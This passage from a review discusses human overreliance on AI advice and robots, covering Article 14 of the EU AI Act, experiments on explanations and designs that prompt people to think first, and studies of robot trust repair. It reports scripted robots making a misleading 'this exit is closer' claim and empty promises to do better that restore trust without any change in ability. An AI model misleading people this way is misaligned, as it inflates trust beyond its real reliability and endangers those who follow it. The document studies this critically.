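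A warning that reduces overtrust could also make people reject correct advice too often. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the Act may encourage providers to err on the side of underreliance, since it mentions only overreliance. The extra mistakes would then harm the employer and the people affected by its decisions.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Pairs of students in the simulated cockpit did no better than students working alone, but each student in a pair could leave the checking to the other. Separate checks should work better if the second person does not simply trust the first.

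### Explanations that persuade

An explanation can show people where a machine has gone wrong, or it can just give them another reason to agree with it. Nayyar and colleagues found signs of the latter in an online evacuation experiment, in which a robot pointed one way and a crowd ran the other. The robot had already led participants in a figure-of-eight around some office cubicles on the way to a meeting room. When the emergency began, it displayed one of four messages, each to about 60 people. The first asked whether they would like to follow the robot, and the other three added a reason.

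| The robot's message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| A request, with no reason | 22% |
| "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

The message "Because I am a robot" gave people no information they couldn't see for themselves, but twice as many people followed with it as with no message. This difference is only suggestive, because it was not statistically significant and the group without a message came from an earlier study. The last two messages did significantly better than no message.

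The most persuasive message was also misleading, because the two exits were equally far away. Participants could not check it in the time they had. In a second experiment, a longer message said that the robot had learned all the exits and could use its camera to find the nearest clear one. The longer message persuaded no more people than the short one and added about 7.5 seconds to the evacuation.

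Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested explanations that people had time to read. They chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as its users, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a US law school entrance test. Everyone who had the AI saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

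On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the words its answer was based on were right 88% of the time. On all three tasks, adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the AI's answer and confidence alone.

Average accuracy hardly changed because two effects roughly cancelled out. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, people did better with explanations when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes there were on reviews that people found easy, so they may have noticed the errors and learned to rely on the AI less.

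The logic questions show most clearly why explanations can mislead. A researcher wrote an argument for every possible answer, right or wrong, in the same concise style. A plausible argument for a wrong answer can persuade people as well as one for a right answer, so such arguments increase the AI's influence without helping people tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

Bansal and colleagues also tried a more candid design, which added the case for a second answer when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed less often with the AI's low-confidence answers but, as with some confidence displays, their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

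### Explanations that make checking easier

In many of these tasks, checking the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task. For example, checking whether highlighted words are representative of a review means reading the whole review, which is also what someone would do to judge it themselves. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that this is why earlier studies found no benefit from explanations. They propose that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, so explanations should reduce overreliance if they make checking much easier.

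They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits from a maze was the true one. A simulated AI, usually set to be right 80% of the time, suggested an exit. For some participants, it also highlighted its route, which passed through a wall whenever the suggested exit was wrong. In a large maze, checking the highlighted route for walls is much quicker than finding the way out.

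The highlighted route reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted, but only in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares). It made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. People given the route in words ("left, up, right" and so on) accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people given no explanation, presumably because following the words through the maze was tedious.

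Making the error more obvious helped further. In one version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion. The sample was small, so perhaps as many as a fifth of similar users would still sometimes accept one, but the result suggests that people rarely follow a machine when they can see at a glance that it is wrong.

People also checked more when they had more to gain. In another experiment, 114 people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each right answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them 1 cent. If an AI is wrong one time in five, someone who catches and corrects every error gains, on average, 10 cents per maze by checking when right answers earn 50 cents, but only a fifth of a cent when they earn 1 cent. When the gain is that small, accepting the AI's answer may be a sensible way to save effort.

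In the largest mazes, the highlighted route also raised overall accuracy, so people had not just become more suspicious. But these mazes were unusually favourable to explanations, because every wrong answer had a visible flaw. In real systems, a wrong answer may have no visible flaw, which may be one reason image explanations did so little for the clinicians who saw the biased model. An explanation is more likely to help if it points to something a person can check quickly. For example, a prescribing program that warns of an allergy could show the line in the patient's record that records the allergy.

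### Making people think first

Buçinca and colleagues tried to make people more willing to check an AI's advice instead of making checking easier. They asked participants to look at photographs of meals, find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals and explained its suggested replacements.

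Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think for themselves:

- They made their own choice first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds for the advice while a message said that the AI was processing the image.
- They saw the advice only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

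The results of the three designs did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined them. The analysis covered 199 people, who each used two of the study's designs. The table shows how well they identified the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Designs that encouraged thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
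| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | | 64% | 48% |

The new designs reduced overreliance considerably, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than they would have alone. Overall accuracy barely changed because people also used correct advice less. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with the new designs. At those rates, making people think first improves decisions only if the AI is right less than about 80% of the time, though this is a rough estimate from small differences.

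People also found these designs less pleasant, though the evidence is mixed. They rated the designs significantly more complex than immediate advice (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). Average trust was slightly lower (3.72 compared with 3.91), as was willingness to use the system often (3.62 compared with 3.78), but both differences could be due to chance. Across participants, those who trusted and liked the system more did worse when its advice was wrong. A developer who chooses the design users say they prefer may therefore choose the one that most often leads them to follow wrong advice.

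The new designs also helped some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured "need for cognition", which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, high scorers got both the ingredient and its replacement right more often with the new designs (11% compared with 2%). Low scorers did not improve significantly on the full task, although they got better at identifying the ingredient. Designs that demand more thought may therefore be least helpful to the people most inclined to accept an answer without thinking about it.

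### Apologies, promises and a doubtful claim

Robots can also admit mistakes afterwards. Robinette, Howard and Wagner, in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), tested whether admitting a mistake persuades people to follow a robot again. Participants used a virtual office much like the one in the online mazes. A robot led them to a meeting room, either directly or on a detour through another room. A fire alarm then sounded, and they had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to a marked one about as far away.

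When the robot displayed no message, 71% of participants followed it if it had earlier guided them efficiently, but only 24% did if it had taken a detour. In other groups, the robot took the detour and then displayed a speech bubble, either when it reached the meeting room or during the emergency.

| When | What the speech bubble contained | Followed significantly more than a silent robot? |
|---|---|---|
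| After the detour | "I'm very sorry it took so long to get here." | No |
| After the detour | "I promise to be a better guide next time." | No |
| During the emergency | An apology for taking so long to reach the meeting room | Yes |
| During the emergency | "I promise to be a better guide this time." | Yes |
| During the emergency | "This exit is closer." | Yes |
| During the emergency | Nothing | No |

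The apology and promise during the emergency brought the share of participants who followed the robot back up to about the level for the efficient robot. The claim that the exit was closer also worked, although it was not clearly true. Participants had half a minute to escape and, understandably, didn't try to confirm it.

The researchers suggest that a promise about "next time" sounds empty because there may not be a next time, while "this time" is a definite commitment. A simpler explanation is that the later message was in front of people as they made their choice. They could remember the earlier message when asked afterwards, but they may not have been thinking about it when the alarm sounded.

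The effect of timing is well supported for promises but less so for apologies. People followed the robot significantly more often after the later promise than after the earlier one. The difference between the two apologies could be due to chance, so the early apology may also have helped a little.

The analysis probably also overstates how well the messages would work in practice. The researchers recruited 480 people but analysed only 319, mainly because they excluded those who could not correctly identify the robot's message. Judging from their statistics, between 25 and 41 people remained in each group with a speech bubble, compared with 56 and 58 in the two groups without one. The results for the messages therefore describe people who had read and remembered them, and who may have paid more attention to the robot.

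### Why trust repair can produce overtrust

None of these messages made the robot any better at finding an exit, yet people relied on it more after it apologised. When a machine makes mistakes, the resulting loss of trust may bring people's trust closer to what the machine can do. An apology can undo this correction and leave people trusting the machine more than its performance justifies.

A sensible person should become more confident in a machine after a message only if a good machine is more likely to give that message than a bad one. In terms of odds:

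odds that the machine is good after the message = odds before the message × (chance that a good machine gives it ÷ chance that a bad machine gives it)

If a developer programs every robot to apologise after every detour, good and bad robots are equally likely to apologise, so the apology shouldn't change how much people trust the robot. Between people, an apology or promise can be better evidence, because someone who regrets a mistake may try harder next time, which a robot running the same software on the same map can't do.

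Some admissions of error give people useful information about a robot. A robot that recognises it has taken a detour can detect at least one kind of error, so it may deserve more trust than one that makes the same mistake without detecting it. If a robot truthfully reports that it has corrected its map, people have good reason to follow it again. A promise to do better gives a false impression of the robot's abilities if nothing has changed.

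Trust repair can also be useful, because people sometimes lose too much trust after one mistake and refuse a machine that would help them. In the simulated office, the two exits were about equally far away, so participants who forgave the robot lost little by it. The experiment shows that an apology can restore reliance, but not that relying on the robot was a mistake. The danger is that the same words would presumably work just as well for a robot pointing to a blocked exit.

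### More recent work on trust repair

Recent studies mostly measure whether people say they trust the robot again. The UC Merced study measured behaviour instead, but it had no comparison group whose robot did not mention its errors. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, had 30 people work with a four-legged robot on two tasks like those on a building site. The robot fetched bricks in one and counted them in the other. After a failure, it displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

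Trust ratings then recovered 44% of what they had lost in the fetching task and 38% in the counting task. Most of the recovery was in ratings of how the robot interacted and communicated, while ratings of its competence recovered only partly. This is somewhat reassuring, since an apology is better evidence of good communication than of skill. But someone who gives the robot another job because it apologised may still be trusting it too much. The researchers compared each person's ratings over time but did not compare the robot with one that didn't apologise, so some of the recovery might have happened without the apology.

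*Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality* (Shill, Hakim and Dey, 2024) reports an even more favourable response. Its 94 participants asked a small humanoid robot ten easy questions, such as how many sides a triangle has. The researchers had the robot get some wrong and apologise each time. Afterwards, 84% of participants said they trusted it more when it acknowledged its errors.

If participants really trusted the robot's answers more after hearing it get such questions wrong, their trust rose when it should have fallen. But they may have meant only that they prefer a robot that admits mistakes to one that doesn't, which is reasonable. The study can't show which they meant, because every participant heard the apologies and the researchers relied on self-reported trust. More than half of the participants said they were less forgiving of robots than of people.

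Attempts to repair trust after a robot fails do not always work. In *The Impact of Anthropomorphic Cues and Explanations on Trust Formation* (2024), 54 people searched houses in virtual reality with the help of a robot that failed. Neither explaining the failure nor making the robot communicate in a more human way had a significant effect on their trust. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

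Explanations may also make people more willing to accept robots as authorities. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Robots are enforcing rules. How they treat people matters* (2026) reports that people trust robots in positions of authority more when the robots explain themselves clearly and enforce rules consistently. Consistent enforcement is a fair reason to trust a robot to apply a rule evenly, but it is not evidence that the robot has correctly identified who broke the rule.
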